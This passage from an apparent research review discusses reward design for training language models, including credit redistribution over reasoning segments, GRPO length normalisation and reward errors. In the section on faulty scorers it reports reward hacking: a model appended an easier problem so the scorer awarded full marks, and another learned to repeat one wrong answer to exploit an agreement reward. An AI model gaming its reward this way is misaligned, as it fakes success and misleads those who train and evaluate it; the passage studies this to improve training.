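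The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in this way and tested it on 240 tasks. It succeeded on 28.3 per cent of them, compared with 20.4 per cent before training, 25.0 per cent with PPO and 26.3 per cent with GRPO. That is eight more tasks than with PPO and five more than with GRPO, differences that could easily be due to chance.

The source of the gain is also unclear. A success requires a plan that works and a conversation that supports it, and the potential measures only whether the plan works. Yet the agents trained with potentials produced working plans in 52.9 per cent of tasks, the same share as those trained with GRPO, so their lead came from the conversations.

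### Dividing the outcome among segments of reasoning

*RREDCoT* adapts RUDDER to long reasoning, using the language model itself instead of RUDDER's separate network. The method splits the finished reasoning at markers such as line breaks, then merges neighbouring pieces, starting with those where the model was least uncertain about its next words, until it reaches the desired number of segments. After each segment, it computes the probabilities the model assigns to the correct answer and a reference solution, given the reasoning so far. The change in these probabilities, after rescaling, is the segment's share of the outcome.

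This requires no extra text, whereas finishing the solution many times from each segment would be much slower. Training still took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as without redistribution. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after 500 training steps.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
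| AIME 2026 | 26.7 | 44.2 | 47.5 |
| Minerva | 90.6 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH500 | 78.1 | 80.4 | 82.3 |

RREDCoT did better on four of the five benchmarks, mostly by a few points. An AIME competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. Because GRPO used less computation for its 500 steps, the table does not show which method would do better with equal computation.

The researchers argue that their method does not change which policy is best, because the shares add up to 1. But in this experiment they rescaled the shares so that their absolute values add up to 1. Changes of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1 then become shares of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.6. An answer with a detour in its reasoning can therefore receive less than its full reward, and RUDDER's theorem no longer applies. In a smaller experiment, they rescaled the shares differently, so that they do add up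 to 1.

Correct totals would not be enough either, because the update for each token uses only its own segment's share, without the shares that follow. If the decisive segment receives a share of zero, the model learns nothing about that segment from that answer. RUDDER's shortcut of averaging only immediate rewards can fail in the same way.

The shares also depend on the reference solution. *RREDCoT* shows mathematically that its estimate is too low when the model could succeed in ways that the reference leaves out, so a segment that starts a valid but unusual proof may receive little credit. The paper assumes that such cases are rare in mathematics, where problems tend to have a single answer, but the same answer can often be proved in several ways.

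They also defend GRPO's usual practice of dividing each answer's update by the answer's length. They say that dividing by a constant instead, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, changes the best policy. Under the policy gradient theorem, which Yang and colleagues set out, the opposite seems true. When the only reward is for the outcome and there is no discounting, every token should get the same weight. A constant divisor rescales all updates equally. Dividing by length gives each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens ten times the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers. Verma likewise credits Dr. GRPO with removing a length bias.

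### When the scorer is wrong

All these repairs change how a reward combines scores, but they do not correct a scorer that gives bad answers high scores. For example, the reward in the first row of the ScalePRM table used only the final verdict and had no step scores to add up. The model attempted the problem and then appended a different problem that it could solve. The scorer graded the appended problem and gave full marks. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

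Potential-based shaping would have preserved this failure. Rahman and colleagues stopped the failure by rejecting any response with more than one final answer or with text after the answer. They also tried rewarding agreement among the model's 16 answers. That worked for about 150 steps, until the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

A scorer's mistakes are more dangerous when it supplies the outcome reward than when it supplies only a potential. In the study of social agents, a program checked the plans, but a language model judged the conversations, and its scores made up a fifth of the final reward. Such judges can be too generous. Across 13 models, 36 per cent of conversations failed the full check even though a language model had rated them at least 8 out of 10 for reaching their goal.

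Verma suggests training the model to match a stronger model's probabilities for each token instead of using a learned scorer. The model then has no scorer to exploit, but it also copies the stronger model's mistakes.

A scorer's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. Rahman and colleagues compared two versions of their scorer on a standard test of finding the first mistake in a solution. The version that judged steps without explanation scored 67.5, and the one that explained its judgements scored 65.7. But when used as training rewards, the version that explained its judgements led to higher accuracy, 47.4 per cent compared with 44.1 per cent.

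### Reward errors that do no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why accuracy can be a poor guide. They analyse policy gradients for a single prompt with a finite set of possible answers, each with one reward. In the simplest case, the model's preference for an answer y changes at the rate

probability of y × (reward of y − average reward)

An answer becomes less probable when its reward is below the current average, so the size of any error in that reward hardly matters unless the answer is actually the best one. A wrong reward for a very improbable answer also has little effect, at least for a while. The guarantee for this case weakens quickly because it requires the answer's probability to be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts. It also does little to rule out step inflation, since a 39-step answer may be very improbable at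 first, but the model can reach it by adding one step at a time.

Some reward errors even help. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 29 per cent, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.46. The model's preference for the mediocre answer grows 25 times as fast as its preference for the best one, because it gives the mediocre answer so much more often. Once it gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the best answer is very rare and only 0.2 better than average, so the model nearly stops improving.

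If the mediocre answer is wrongly given a reward of −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the best answer gains probability. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is improbable enough at the start. This is consistent with the earlier results on objective bias, because the best answer still has the highest reward, while the error changes how fast the model finds it.

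They tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both, so a response that followed both earned the highest score under either reward. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked.

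The analysis treats an answer as a whole, so it applies to step rewards only through their total. A designer also can't use it to decide in advance when to give partial credit. In some experiments where one instruction was much easier than the other, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues also adjusted the usual accuracy measure for reward models to ignore errors that are harmless according to their theory. Across 13 reward models, the adjusted measure usually predicted training results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4.
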